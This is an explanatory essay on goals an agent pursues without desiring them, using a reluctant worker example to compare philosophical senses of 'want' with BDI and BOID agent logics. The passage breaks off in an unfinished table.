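# Instrumental goals that an agent adopts without desiring them

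## Desires, goals and the case of the reluctant worker

An instrumental goal is one that an agent adopts because it believes that reaching it would serve some further end. A person who wants to catch an early flight sets out to wake at five, and someone who wants to drive legally sets out to pass a test. Agents often have no liking for their instrumental goals. Philosophers of action have long discussed such cases, and computer scientists ran into them again when they began writing logics and programs for agents with explicit beliefs and goals.

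The reluctant worker is an employee who badly wants a promotion but dislikes hard work. The worker believes that only hard work will bring the promotion, so resolves to work hard and gives up some free evenings to stay late. Does the worker want to work hard?

A worker who stays late to earn a promotion would probably deny wanting to work hard. The late evenings don't appeal to the worker, who would go home at five if the promotion came some other way. A colleague might reply that the worker freely chose to stay, and so must want to work hard more than to go home. Both answers sound right, but they contradict each other if "want" means the same thing in each.

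### Two senses of "want"

*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, the narrator is about to go for a walk when he receives a note from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed. He visits the acquaintance reluctantly, and says afterwards that he did not want to make the visit at all. A reader may object that he was free to take the walk, so he must have wanted the visit most. Heathwood thinks both are right, because they use "want" in different senses. Derek Parfit gave a shorter argument for the same conclusion. When two friends are planning a day together, one may say that she doesn't want them to do what she wants them to do, because she wants them to do what her friend wants. The remark makes sense, but its first half would contradict itself if "want" had only one meaning.

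In the narrow sense, to desire something is to find it attractive in itself. Heathwood describes a person with such a desire as at least somewhat enthusiastic about the thing and inclined to view it with pleasure. People can voluntarily do things they have no desire to do in this sense. In the broad sense, to desire something is to favour it on balance, for any reason, including its usefulness. Heathwood's nearest equivalent is "behavioural desire", a state that disposes a person to act in whatever ways they believe would bring the thing about. Doing something voluntarily entails wanting to do it in the behavioural sense.

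Strength is also measured differently in the two senses. The strength of a narrow desire is the degree of attraction. The strength of a behavioural desire depends on what the person would choose, which may give only a ranking of options. The worker's behavioural desire to stay late therefore ranks above the desire to go home, even though staying late may not attract the worker at all.

Many philosophers have made roughly this distinction in other terms. Heathwood's survey includes Wayne Davis's "volitive" and "appetitive" desires and David Lewis's "cold" and "warm" ones, and goes back to David Hume's calm and violent passions. Hume's remarks suggest a single state with two magnitudes, its influence on the will and its violence, whereas most of the later writers speak of two states. Heathwood thinks the choice matters little as long as either magnitude can be zero. The worker's case supports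 this, since the same facts can be described as an attitude to hard work that has much influence and no warmth, or as a broad desire without a narrow one.

Whether the worker desires to work hard depends on the theory of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. On this theory, the worker desires to work hard. Critics point to dispositions that look nothing like desires. In Dennis Stampe's example, a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault and, out of nerves, becomes disposed to serve that way. On a rival theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure when it seems that one has it, so the worker does not desire to work hard.

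The worker can be described without settling this dispute, as long as the two states have different names. Here, "desire" has the narrow sense unless otherwise stated. The broad sense is common in philosophy, and PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes that "desire" often serves as a technical term for any motivating state. But under that usage, agents by definition desire whatever they pursue, so the definition already settles whether the worker desires to work.

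An agent can still find something attractive when it is only a means. Heathwood imagines a father who very much wants to see top grades on his son's report card. He may want them only for what they will lead to, yet the sight of them delights him. The reluctant worker feels no attraction to the means at all, and it is disputed whether the worker must still have some derived desire for it.

### Beliefs, goals and intentions

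The remaining terms are easier to fix.

| Term | Meaning | The worker's case |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A state in which the agent takes something to be true, rightly or wrongly | A senior post will fall vacant in the spring |
| Desire (narrow sense) | Finding a state of affairs attractive in itself | Promotion appeals, and so does a free evening |
| Desire (broad sense) | Favouring something on balance, for whatever reason, including its usefulness | The worker favours staying late over going home |
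| End | What an agent uses a means to bring about | The promotion |
| Means-end belief | The belief that doing one thing would bring about another, or that the second requires the first | Promotion requires hard work |
| Goal | A state or action that the agent has selected to bring about | Getting promoted, and also working hard |
| Intention | A goal to which the agent has a commitment, which guides its planning and resists casual reconsideration | Staying late until the spring, and turning down invitations that clash |
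| Instrumental goal | A goal that the agent adopts because it believes the goal serves an end | Working hard |

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires and goals by their "direction of fit". Beliefs should match the world, so a worker who learns that the firm promotes strictly by seniority should give up any belief to the contrary. Desires and goals motivate an agent to change the world to match them, so a worker's desire for a promotion is not defective just because no promotion has come yet.

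Desires and goals are easy to confuse because they share a direction of fit. In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg distinguish them by feasibility and consistency. An agent may desire things that are impossible or that exclude each other. Its goals result from a decision process that filters its motivations, and theorists usually require that the agent be able to achieve them all together. The worker can reasonably desire both the promotion and a life of free evenings, but cannot reasonably have both as goals while believing that promotion takes hard work.

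An intention involves a commitment that a mere desire lacks. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, illustrate this with a lecturer who intends to speak in Amsterdam tomorrow. The lecturer makes sure the laptop is in the bag, cancels other plans and, after deciding to go by car, has no more reason to study train timetables. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, divides an intention into the intention *that* something be the case, such as being in Naples tomorrow, and the intention *to do* what this takes, such as catching the train. The reluctant worker wants the promotion as much as ever and is reluctant only about doing what it takes to get it.

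Some would not call the lower layer a goal. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), which sets out a computational framework for how brains handle goals, includes the principle that "aversive goal is an oxymoron". On this view, all goals are attractive, and one must distinguish a goal from the actions it requires and the feelings that come with pursuing it. The worker's only goal would then be promotion, and hard work would be an action that goal requires.

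This account fits poorly with what happens after an agent has chosen a means. The worker has to arrange to work hard, perhaps by finding someone to collect the children or by asking for larger projects. These steps serve the hard work directly and the promotion only through it. The worker can also succeed at working hard and still not get the promotion. Something that an agent selects, plans for and can fail at is a goal in the sense defined above, whatever the agent feels about it.

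### The belief-desire-intention model

Much of the exact work on these states belongs to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition, which began in philosophy. In a 1987 book, Michael Bratman argued that beliefs and desires alone cannot account for practical reasoning. People have too little time to keep working out the best action, so they make plans in advance and let those plans guide their later thinking. Bratman held that the resulting intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, and separately Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, then developed formal logics with operators for what an agent believes, prefers or intends and axioms that connect them. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) set out to connect this kind of theory to working software, and toolkits such as Jadex now let programmers build BDI agents. A BDI agent is one modelled or programmed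 with separate stores of beliefs, desires and intentions. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the usual cycle, in which the agent updates its beliefs from what it senses, generates desires, filters out those it believes unrealistic and acts on the intentions that remain.

In practice, the store of desires often holds goals instead. Dignum and colleagues call desires "the Cinderella of the BDI trinity" and observe that most formal treatments contain desires or goals but seldom both. In their original 1991 report, Rao and Georgeff immediately turned desires into goals. Michael Wooldridge began a book by allowing desires to conflict but later gave them an axiom that forbids it. Cohen and Levesque used what Meyer and colleagues call "realistic preference", roughly a desire already filtered by the agent's beliefs about what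 is feasible.

Some later work still equates goals with desires. Agiollo and Omicini write "goals (desires)" when they summarise the logics. *POSIM* (2026), which presents a simulation of opinion on social media, describes desires in classical BDI theory as "goal states the agent wishes to achieve", although in its simulation desires are users' motivations for joining a discussion. Other papers define goals in terms of desire. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) defines a goal as a set of world states that an agent "desires to achieve" by its own action. *A logical model of Theory of Mind for virtual agents* (2014), which simulates job interviews, defines goals as sufficiently strong desires that are consistent and that the agent believes achievable.

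Treating every goal as a desire does no harm for many purposes. A program that books train tickets needs a specification of what to bring about, and it doesn't matter whether the program finds that outcome attractive. But anyone who applies such a definition to the reluctant worker must either invent a desire for hard work or deny that working hard is one of the worker's goals. Castelfranchi objects to the BDI usage on similar grounds, since desires arise within the agent and are usually pleasant, while people also have goals that come from duties and other people's orders. Castelfranchi's definition of "goal" is broader than the one in the table because it includes things no one can bring about, such as a sunny day, but the objection does not depend on that difference.

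### Goals without desires, and desires without goals

An agent may have a goal without a matching desire, as the worker does with hard work, or a desire that never becomes a goal. The worker would love a long stretch of leisure but does nothing to get it, because taking it would mean missing the promotion.

Dignum and colleagues give examples of intention without desire and of desire without intention. Someone may intend to finish a paper over the weekend while desiring not to work that weekend, and someone else may desire to insult the boss but never intend to do it. They conclude that no general axiom lets us infer intention from desire or desire from intention. In symbols, with D for desire and I for intention, neither D(φ) → I(φ) nor I(φ) → D(φ) holds for every φ. They add that an agent is unlikely to intend something it has no motivation to do. The weekend writer has some reason to finish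 the paper, and the reluctant worker is motivated by the promotion.

A desire may not become a goal because the agent thinks the thing it desires is impossible or sees no way to influence it. The agent may also be able to get what it desires but give something else priority, as the worker does with leisure. An observer who sees only what the worker does can't detect the desire for leisure, so behavior is an uncertain guide to what an agent desires, as well as to whether it desires the goals it pursues.

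### Obligations, requests and the instrumental route

Besides means-end beliefs, undesired goals can come from obligations and norms, which Dignum and colleagues trace to an agent's dealings with other agents. An obligation typically arises from something the agent has done, such as making a promise or agreeing to a request, and failure to meet it usually carries a penalty. A norm belongs to a group or a role, as when a university expects certain conduct of its lecturers. In their model, the agent first weighs desires, obligations and norms against one another to form its goals, and then reasons about means to form its intentions.

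They show how these sources can clash through the example of a software agent that must buy one book as cheaply as possible. It bids $35 in an eBay auction and promises to buy through a broker, El Cheapo, if the broker can find a copy for under $30. Its owner then needs the book by Monday, so it orders a copy from Amazon for $40. The eBay bid wins, and the broker finds a copy for $28. The agent now has three obligations and a budget of $50. Its desire to pay little favours the broker. The penalties favour Amazon, which can charge a $10 cancellation fee, and a norm that public commitments come first favours eBay.

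Kenneth Arrow's work on social choice, which Dignum and colleagues draw on, shows that no method of combining such rankings satisfies every desirable condition. A designer can rank the sources in a fixed order, which produces a "dutiful" agent if obligations come first and a "hedonistic" one if desires do. Dignum and colleagues also suggest following any option that two of the three sources prefer, but this rule doesn't settle the case of the book, where all three disagree.

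Under the two-out-of-three rule, obligations and norms together can override desire, so that the agent adopts a goal it does not desire. Dignum and colleagues argue that the agent should comply because other agents might otherwise impose sanctions that hamper its own goals later, which is a means-end belief. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) goes further and states as a principle that an agent adopts a goal or a norm only if it believes that doing so serves goals it already has. If that were true of agents in general, every undesired goal from a duty or a request would be instrumental.

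Goals that an agent adopts without desiring them probably don't always serve a further goal. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) uses "goal adoption" for cases in which one agent takes on a goal because it believes that another agent has it. Often the motive is exchange, as with Adam Smith's baker, who supplies the customer's dinner to earn his own income. Castelfranchi also allows for rare cases in which adoption serves no further goal of the helper's. A person who keeps a promise only because they made it seems to be in a similar position, since keeping it serves no other goal of theirs.

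Whether an undesired goal is instrumental therefore depends on the agent's reason for adopting it, so the same act can serve an instrumental goal in one case and not in another. An employee who stays late to avoid dismissal has an instrumental goal, but one who stays because the contract requires it, and who would stay even if leaving had no consequences, is meeting an obligation. The reluctant worker is a simpler case than either because it involves no promise or order, only a desire for promotion and a belief about what promotion requires.

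## How a belief about means produces a new goal

Computer scientists have tried to write the reluctant worker's step from wanting a promotion to working hard as a formal inference that a program could carry out. Ordinary deductive logic is poorly suited to this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. But the worker should drop the goal of working hard after learning that the firm promotes strictly by seniority, or that the promotion isn't worth the late evenings.

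### Default rules and extensions

Reasoning of this kind is "defeasible", meaning that the reasoner can withdraw a conclusion on learning more (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Non-monotonic Logic*, 2001). In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter proposed formalising it with default rules, which allow a conclusion unless something blocks it. Antoniou's tutorial on the subject takes examples from the law. A court assumes that the accused is innocent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Under German law, the authorities usually expel a foreigner who has committed a crime, but political refugee status blocks that conclusion.

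The simplest default rules have the form A ⇒ C. If the agent accepts A, and nothing else it accepts rules out C, then it accepts C. Some rules have no condition and are written ⊤ ⇒ C, where ⊤ stands for something that is always true. Under such a rule, the agent accepts C unless something rules it out.

An extension is a consistent set of conclusions that an agent reaches by applying its rules until no remaining rule can add another. The same rules may yield several extensions. *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason 2010) gives the example of a porch light. The speaker has asked a daughter to turn the light off, which is a reason to believe it is off. But it was on when the speaker last saw it, which is a reason to believe it is on. Whichever conclusion the speaker draws first blocks the other, so there are two extensions. The speaker settles on "off" because the daughter is pretty reliable, but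 Reiter's logic provides no basis for that choice.

### Wishes and wants

In work first published in 2000, Thomason used default rules for desires as well as beliefs. Planning programs usually receive their goals as part of the problem and never drop one as not worth pursuing. People planning a holiday, however, often start with a list of places they would love to see, find that the fares and travelling time are excessive, and visit fewer of them. To do the same, a program would have to derive its goals from something else, and Thomason proposed desires.

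Thomason calls the desires that go into this process "wishes" and those that survive it "wants". Wants correspond to goals in the sense used here. Thomason does not separate the narrow sense of "desire" from the broad one. Wishes may be infeasible, or they may clash with each other or with an existing intention, as when someone would like a nap but intends to catch a plane.

One of Thomason's examples concerns a customer who would like decaffeinated coffee. It has four rules:

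- Belief: ⊤ ⇒ coffee is available
- Belief: coffee is available ⇒ decaf is available
- Desire: coffee is available ⇒ I have decaf
- Belief: I have decaf ⇒ I order decaf

These rules yield a single extension, in which coffee and decaf are available and the customer orders decaf and has it. No rule expresses a desire to order anything. The extension includes ordering because the customer wants decaf and believes they must order it to have it, just as the worker comes to pursue hard work. Thomason admits that the last rule is crude. A better system would derive the fact that ordering is the way to get decaf.

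Such a logic can't give beliefs and desires the same rank. Suppose a hiker thinks that it is going to rain, believes that rain will mean getting wet, and would like to stay dry even if it rains. The first two are the beliefs ⊤ ⇒ rain and rain ⇒ wet, and the third is the desire rain ⇒ not wet. If all three rules had the same rank, there would be an extension in which it rains and the hiker stays dry only because the hiker would like to, which is wishful thinking. Thomason adds the case of someone who is away from home, believes that their umbrella is at home, and would like to have it in an hour. Without a ban on wishful thinking, that person could adopt the plan of simply waiting for the umbrella.

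Thomason therefore gives beliefs priority. A desire rule cannot apply if the belief rules whose conditions already hold would together rule out its conclusion. Once the hiker accepts that it will rain, the belief rule implies that the hiker will get wet, so the desire rule cannot apply and the only remaining extension is {rain, wet}.

Giving beliefs priority over desires does not settle conflicts among desires. In a longer version of the example, the wet hiker would like to change into dry clothes, but this means going home and walking an extra two hours, which the hiker would dislike. There are two extensions, one in which the hiker gets dry but walks further and one in which the hiker stays wet and avoids the extra walk. Thomason leaves the choice between them to some other method, such as comparing their drawbacks. The reluctant worker would also face two extensions, one with both promotion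 and hard work and one with neither.

### How BOID generates goals

In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) adopted Thomason's use of extensions and added a way for an agent to choose which of its desires and obligations to follow. This choice is the main problem for their agent, which is overloaded with input. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, four components that each hold their own default rules. A goal-generation module combines these rules into an extension, and a planning module then looks for actions that would achieve it.

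Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, set out the procedure in a convenient form. A rule a ⇒ b is "strictly applicable" to an extension E if a follows from E while neither b nor its negation does. In symbols, with Th(E) for everything that follows logically from E, the conditions are a ∈ Th(E), b ∉ Th(E) and ¬b ∉ Th(E). A priority function, ρ, gives every rule a whole number, and rules with higher numbers go first. (In the 2001 version, lower numbers go first.) The agent then proceeds as follows:

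1. It starts with its observations, which no rule can override.
2. It finds all the rules that are strictly applicable to the extension so far.
3. It applies the one with the highest priority and adds the conclusion to the extension. If several rules tie for the highest priority, it applies each of them to a separate copy.
4. It returns to step 2 with each extension it now has, and stops when no rule can add anything.

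Ties in priority produce multiple extensions. In one of Dastani and van der Torre's examples, an agent believes that it is in a non-smoking area. It intends to smoke, but it also intends not to smoke when in a non-smoking area. If the conditional intention has the higher priority, there is only one extension, in which the agent is in a non-smoking area and does not smoke. If the two intentions have equal priority, there is a second extension in which the agent smokes.

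An agent's type depends on the order of its components. Four components can be ordered in 24 ways, and Dastani and van der Torre call an agent "realistic" if it has one of the six orders that put beliefs first. A realistic agent is also "stable" if its intentions override its desires, "social" if its obligations override its desires, and "selfish" if its desires override its obligations. After applying each rule from another component, a realistic agent returns to its belief rules to see what else it should now accept. The 2001 design includes feedback loops for this, so that the agent can consider all the effects of an action before committing itself.

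Broersen and colleagues illustrate the difference between types of agent with a trip to a conference. The agent intends to go and is obliged not to spend too much if it does. It would like a good hotel, but a secretary has already booked an expensive flight, and the agent believes that keeping costs down would now mean a cheap hotel. A social agent applies the obligation before the desire. The belief rule then adds the cheap hotel to the extension, so the desire for a good one can no longer apply, and the agent adopts a goal it would rather avoid. A selfish agent applies the desire first and stays in the good hotel.

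### The reluctant worker in BOID

Four rules are enough to describe the worker:

- Belief: promotion ⇒ work
- Belief: no work ⇒ no promotion
- Desire: ⊤ ⇒ promotion
- Desire: ⊤ ⇒ no work

"Work" means hard work throughout. The belief rules have the highest priority, so the worker is a realistic agent. There are no obligations or prior intentions, and the outcome depends on how the two desires rank against each other. BOID can rank them because its priority function can order rules within a component as well as between components.

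Suppose that the desire for promotion ranks higher. The worker begins with an empty extension.

| Extension so far | Applicable rules | Rule the worker applies |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | ⊤ ⇒ promotion; ⊤ ⇒ no work | ⊤ ⇒ promotion |
| {promotion} | promotion ⇒ work; ⊤ ⇒ no work | promotion ⇒ work |
| {promotion, work} | None | None |

Neither belief rule can apply at first, because the worker has not yet accepted either promotion or a life without hard work. Once promotion is in the extension, the belief that it requires hard work conflicts with the dislike of hard work. The belief has priority, so hard work is added to the extension. The rule expressing the dislike can then no longer apply, because its conclusion would contradict the extension. The worker still dislikes hard work, and the rule remains in the desire component, but it has no effect on what the worker will pursue.

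Now suppose that the dislike of work ranks higher. "No work" enters the empty extension first. The belief that there is no promotion without work then adds "no promotion", which blocks the desire for promotion and results in {no work, no promotion}. If the two desires have equal priority, the procedure yields both extensions, and the worker has to choose between them. Broersen and colleagues suggest several ways to choose, including choosing at random and preferring extensions that satisfy more desires, but say that all of them have drawbacks.

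The order of the components also matters. If the desire rules ranked above the belief rules, the worker would accept both being promoted and not working hard before consulting any belief. The belief rules then couldn't add anything, because each would contradict something already in the extension. The worker would aim to be promoted without working hard, despite believing this is impossible.

This derivation meets most of the requirements for an account of instrumental goals. "Work" enters the extension through a belief rule, without any desire for work, and only because promotion is already there. If either the desire for promotion or the belief that connects it with work is removed, the goal is not derived. However, the finished extension is only a set of statements, with no record of which ones the worker desired and which came from beliefs. Expected side effects also enter through belief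 rules, just as means do.

### Why the worker needs both beliefs

The rule "no work ⇒ no promotion" must be stated separately from "promotion ⇒ work" because default rules do not contrapose. A default rule permits an inference from its condition to its conclusion, but not from the negation of its conclusion to the negation of its condition. In ordinary logic, the separate rule would be redundant, since "if promotion, then work" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if no work, then no promotion".

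Without the contrapositive rule, the reluctant worker can go wrong. Suppose again that the dislike of work ranks higher. "No work" enters the extension first, as before, but now no belief rule has "no work" as its condition. The desire for promotion therefore still applies, and "promotion" enters too. The worker should now infer that work is necessary, but the rule promotion ⇒ work cannot apply because the extension already contains "no work". The result is {promotion, no work}.

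This worker is realistic by BOID's definition, since both desires have lower priority than the remaining belief. But priority only matters between rules that are applicable at the same time. The belief becomes applicable only after promotion is in the extension, and by then the dislike of work has blocked it. A realistic agent can therefore end up with goals that it believes it can't achieve together.

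Something similar seems to have happened in the conference example. Broersen and colleagues give the selfish agent's final extension as the conference, the expensive ticket and the good hotel. None of their rules says that an expensive ticket and a good hotel together mean spending too much. By their own procedure, the obligation not to overspend should therefore still apply after the desire for a good hotel, adding "not too much money" to the extension.

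The rules are deliberately one-way. A later paper, *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005), connects BOID's components with input/output logics, which describe operations that resemble inference but are "not in any way reversible". It lists several principles that such an operation may satisfy, including transitivity, by which rules from a to x and from x to y together give a rule from a to y. The list does not include contraposition. There are good reasons to leave it out of a logic of defaults. For example, most people who work at a firm are not its director, but it doesn't follow that the director probably works somewhere else.

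A designer who wants the worker to reason in both directions can write both rules, as above. The designer can also put "if promotion, then work" among the observations as an ordinary logical statement, which the 2001 version of the procedure permits. The contrapositive then follows without a second rule. But observations can't be revised during the reasoning, and an exception, such as a manager who promotes a friend, might overturn the belief that promotion takes hard work.

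### Requirements and sufficient means

So far the worker has believed that promotion *requires* hard work. People often have the weaker belief that some action would bring about what they want, though other actions might too. The natural way to write this belief is work ⇒ promotion, with the action before its effect.

BOID's goal generation cannot derive the goal of working from this belief. The worker accepts promotion as a goal, but the belief rule applies only if work is in the extension, and nothing puts it there. The dislike of work then applies unopposed, and the worker ends up with {promotion, no work}. The means-end belief is never used, though it was what the worker needed to see what to do.

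Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, note this limitation in a related system with rules for beliefs and desires. One could look for goals by applying all the rules forwards from the known facts and the agent's earlier decisions. They say this method is incomplete because it ignores the effects of actions, and recommend it only as a rule of thumb.

In Dastani and van der Torre's own theory, the agent starts from the decisions open to it. It uses its belief rules to work out what would follow from each one, then compares them by the desires they would leave unsatisfied. Deciding to work leads to promotion and leaves only the worker's desire not to work unsatisfied. Deciding not to work leaves the desire for promotion unsatisfied, so the worker should decide to work if that desire ranks higher. Belief rules are not defaults in this theory, and Dastani and van der Torre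 warn that making them defaults leads back to wishful thinking.

The theory defines the positive goals behind a decision as the outcomes that satisfy the agent's desires. Promotion is therefore one of the worker's goals, but working hard is only a decision, much as it is on the view that all goals are attractive. The theory still derives the right decision from a belief that some means is sufficient.

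### Wanting decaf and concluding that there is some

The rules that run from an end to its requirements have a more serious defect, which Thomason found in the original logic. Suppose that someone would like decaf and believes, correctly, that they can only have it if it is available. They have no idea whether it is. The rules are:

- Desire: ⊤ ⇒ I have decaf
- Belief: I have decaf ⇒ decaf is available

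The only extension contains both conclusions. The customer wants decaf and therefore concludes that there must be some. Giving beliefs priority does not prevent this inference, because the customer has no belief that conflicts with the desire.

The rule that produced a sensible result earlier was I have decaf ⇒ I order decaf. Both rules state something that must be true for the customer to have decaf. Ordering makes sense as a new goal because the customer can choose to do it. The customer has no control over whether the café stocks decaf, and needs evidence to believe that it does. The form of the rules does not show this difference.

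The derivation for the reluctant worker has the same weakness. Suppose the worker also believes that promotion requires a vacancy, which adds a third belief rule, promotion ⇒ a senior post is vacant. The worker has no information about whether one is vacant, but BOID adds the vacancy to the extension just as it adds hard work. A worker who reasoned like this would give up evenings for a vacancy that might not exist. The earlier conclusion about work was sensible partly because the only requirement in the example was something the worker could do.

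Thomason does not think the logic is strictly unsound. The extension with decaf in it is correct if read as a description of the best outcome compatible with what the customer believes. But knowing which outcomes one would prefer is of little use without knowing how to bring them about.

An agent looking for means needs to know what would bring about its goal. If it applies rules forwards from the goal "I have decaf", it learns what follows from having decaf. This includes steps it could take, but also circumstances that must already hold and effects that will come later.

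### Checking the plan against beliefs alone

Planning methods start from that second question. A planner has a list of actions, each with preconditions and effects. Ordering decaf, for example, requires that decaf is available and results in the customer having decaf. To reach a goal, a planner can look for an action with the right effect and check whether its preconditions hold. If one does not, the planner looks for another action that would make it hold, and so on back to the present situation. On the worker's list, hard work would be an action with promotion among its effects and a vacancy among its preconditions. Since the worker has no action that creates vacancies, the worker would have to find out whether a vacancy exists.

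Thomason's extended logic combines this with the reasoning about desires in two stages. The agent first forms an extension from its beliefs and desires, much as before, which describes how it would like things to turn out. It then adds a candidate plan, with a number of steps and an action for each. The combination is acceptable only if everything in it follows from the agent's beliefs and the steps of the plan, without relying on desires. The agent can therefore take a possible goal from a desire, but it can't use the desire as evidence that the goal will come about.

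If a customer believes that coffee is available, and that decaf is available wherever coffee is, then ordering decaf is an acceptable one-step plan. If the customer has no information about decaf, no plan is acceptable, because "I have decaf" does not follow from any plan. Waiting for an umbrella is also not an acceptable plan, because none of the agent's beliefs about waiting imply that the umbrella will arrive.

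Thomason tests the logic on the "blocks world", a standard toy problem in which an agent stacks blocks on a table. If all the blocks are on the table and the agent wants block *a* on block *b*, the shortest acceptable plan is to move *a* onto *b*. If it wants both *a* and *b* directly on *c*, which has room for only one block, there are acceptable plans for achieving each goal but none for achieving both.

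The blocks world also exposed a remaining gap. An agent can't change the present, so a desire about the present shouldn't influence its plans. Usually it doesn't, but a problem arises if one adds the statement that if the agent moves *a* to the table, then *b* was not on top of *a* beforehand. This statement is true because the agent can't move a block that has another on top of it. An agent that would like *b* not to be on *a* right now could then "achieve" this by planning to move *a* to the table. The desired fact follows from the plan, as the logic requires, even though the move doesn't cause it.

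The same could happen to the worker. If only senior staff eat in the directors' dining room, then "I eat there" implies "I have been promoted", but eating there would not get the worker promoted. Thomason could exclude statements like the one about moving *a* by restricting the form of the rules, but regards it as ad hoc to ban true statements because of how they are written. The statement fails to support planning because it isn't causal, and Thomason suggests it would be better to represent causes explicitly. A means-end belief has to be about what an action would bring about or make possible, because an action can be reliably connected to an end without helping to achieve it.

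### Adding "in order to" rules to BOID

In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) propose a different remedy that builds backward reasoning into the generation of goals. They trace the decaf problem to using one kind of rule to reason both from a situation that triggers an action and from a future state that the agent hopes to reach. They keep default rules for reasoning from the present situation and add "abductive" rules for reasoning from a purpose.

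Abduction usually means reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. Someone who knows that birds fly and sees an animal flying may guess that it is a bird. As a way of forming beliefs this is risky, since the animal could be a bat. Pandžić and colleagues use the same backward step to get from an end to what it needs. Their rules have the form b ⇐ a, which reads "in order to achieve a, b". The customer has two:

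- Desire: I have decaf ⇐ ⊤
- Belief: decaf is available ⇐ I have decaf

The desire has ⊤ after the arrow because the customer does not want decaf for the sake of anything else. The belief is now that having decaf depends on decaf being available, and the customer can no longer use this belief to conclude that decaf is available.

The extended agent first applies its default rules forwards, using only its beliefs and existing intentions. Its desires and obligations do not directly influence this step. It then deliberates backwards from something it wants or ought to bring about for no further purpose, following the "in order to" rules as far as they go. It rejects any chain that depends on a condition it firmly believes to be false, and uses priorities to choose between competing chains. Finally, it revises its intentions to fit the remaining chains.

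Pandžić and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants dinner. To have dinner it wants to buy pasta, and to buy pasta it intends to go to the supermarket. This backward chain ends with the supermarket, so the agent forms an unconditional intention to go there. It also intends to buy pasta if it goes to the supermarket, and to have dinner if it buys pasta. When the agent next applies its rules forwards, these intentions lead it from the supermarket to the pasta and then to dinner.

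The decaf chain ends with a condition that the customer can't bring about, so they form a conditional intention to have decaf if it is available. This intention has no effect until the customer learns something about availability. If they come to believe that there is coffee and that coffee means decaf, having decaf becomes a goal. If they firmly believe that there is no decaf, they form the intention not to have any in that case. This seems an improvement on Thomason's planning logic, in which a customer without information has no plan, because people often resolve to do something if they get the chance.

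Backward rules also make it easier to see why an agent prefers one goal to another. Pandžić and colleagues discuss someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. In the original BOID, a designer would rank the obligation to help above the obligation to meet the friend, without recording a reason. In the extended version, the agent helps in order to save a life and would meet the friend in order to keep a promise, and the ranking applies to those purposes.

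This account gives the right result for the reluctant worker if the rules are labeled correctly. Suppose the worker desires promotion and, with lower priority, desires not to work hard. If the rule connecting work to promotion is an intention, "in order to be promoted, I intend to work", the backward chain ends with work and the worker forms an unconditional intention to work. If the rule is a belief, as in the decaf example, the worker forms only a conditional intention to be promoted if they work, and treats their own hard work as something to wait for, like the availability of decaf.

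In the extended BOID, the designer distinguishes actions from circumstances by labelling each rule, a distinction the original rules left out. A planner gets this distinction from its list of actions. In the extended BOID, the belief that promotion requires work does not alone produce the goal of working hard. The designer must add that the worker is disposed to take work as a means. Labelling the rule a desire would also produce the goal, but it would attribute to the worker a desire to work for the sake of promotion.

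## Which consequences of a goal become goals

The reluctant worker expects hard work to bring fatigue as well as promotion. BOID would add both the work and the fatigue to the worker's extension, although only the first of these is one of the worker's goals.

The work becomes a goal and the fatigue doesn't because the worker relies on the work to bring the promotion, but doesn't rely on the fatigue for anything. Desire can't explain the difference, because the worker desires neither. Nor can a preference for avoiding one over the other, because the worker would take a pill that prevented fatigue just as gladly as a promotion that required no work.

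### Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber

Bratman illustrated this difference with two wartime pilots, in a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. Both pilots want to weaken the enemy by bombing. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to kill the children and terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried a lot about their deaths but has concluded that destroying the plant outweighs them. Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a means to victory, but on what Bratman calls the commonsense view, Strategic Bomber only expects them.

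Such cases come from debates about the doctrine of double effect, a moral principle that sometimes permits knowingly causing a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Bratman was more interested in the psychology behind the principle. He did not deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally. In his usage, a person can do something intentionally without intending it, if they do it knowingly while carrying out some other intention. The worker may likewise get tired intentionally without having fatigue as a goal.

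Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, points out that the example leaves a lot open. Bratman says that the pilots have different options, and that Strategic Bomber might also bomb the school if that were the only way to weaken the enemy. The two men need not differ in character. Di Nucci then supposes that they share all the relevant beliefs. Both think that killing the children and destroying the plant would each weaken the enemy, and both know that they can't do one without the other. If their aims and beliefs are the same, what makes their intentions different?

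Di Nucci accepts that a pilot in this position might pick one of the two methods, as people do when they have no reason to prefer either. But both pilots would drop the same bombs on the same place, so picking a method must be evident in something other than the bombing.

### Three marks of an intended means

Bratman's account of intention suggests three signs that a consequence is an intended means. The agent has to work out how to bring it about, rules out intentions that would conflict with it, and adjusts its behaviour to secure it.

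Terror Bomber has to find out when the children will be in school. He can't also order a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate them, and if they move to another building, he has to change his target. Strategic Bomber is just as sure that the children will die, but he doesn't have to work out how to kill them. He is free to order the troop movement, and he has no reason to change his target if the children move. This also answers Di Nucci's question, because two pilots with the same beliefs can differ in what they would do if they learned that the school was empty.

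The same marks separate the worker's two expectations.

| Mark | Hard work | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|
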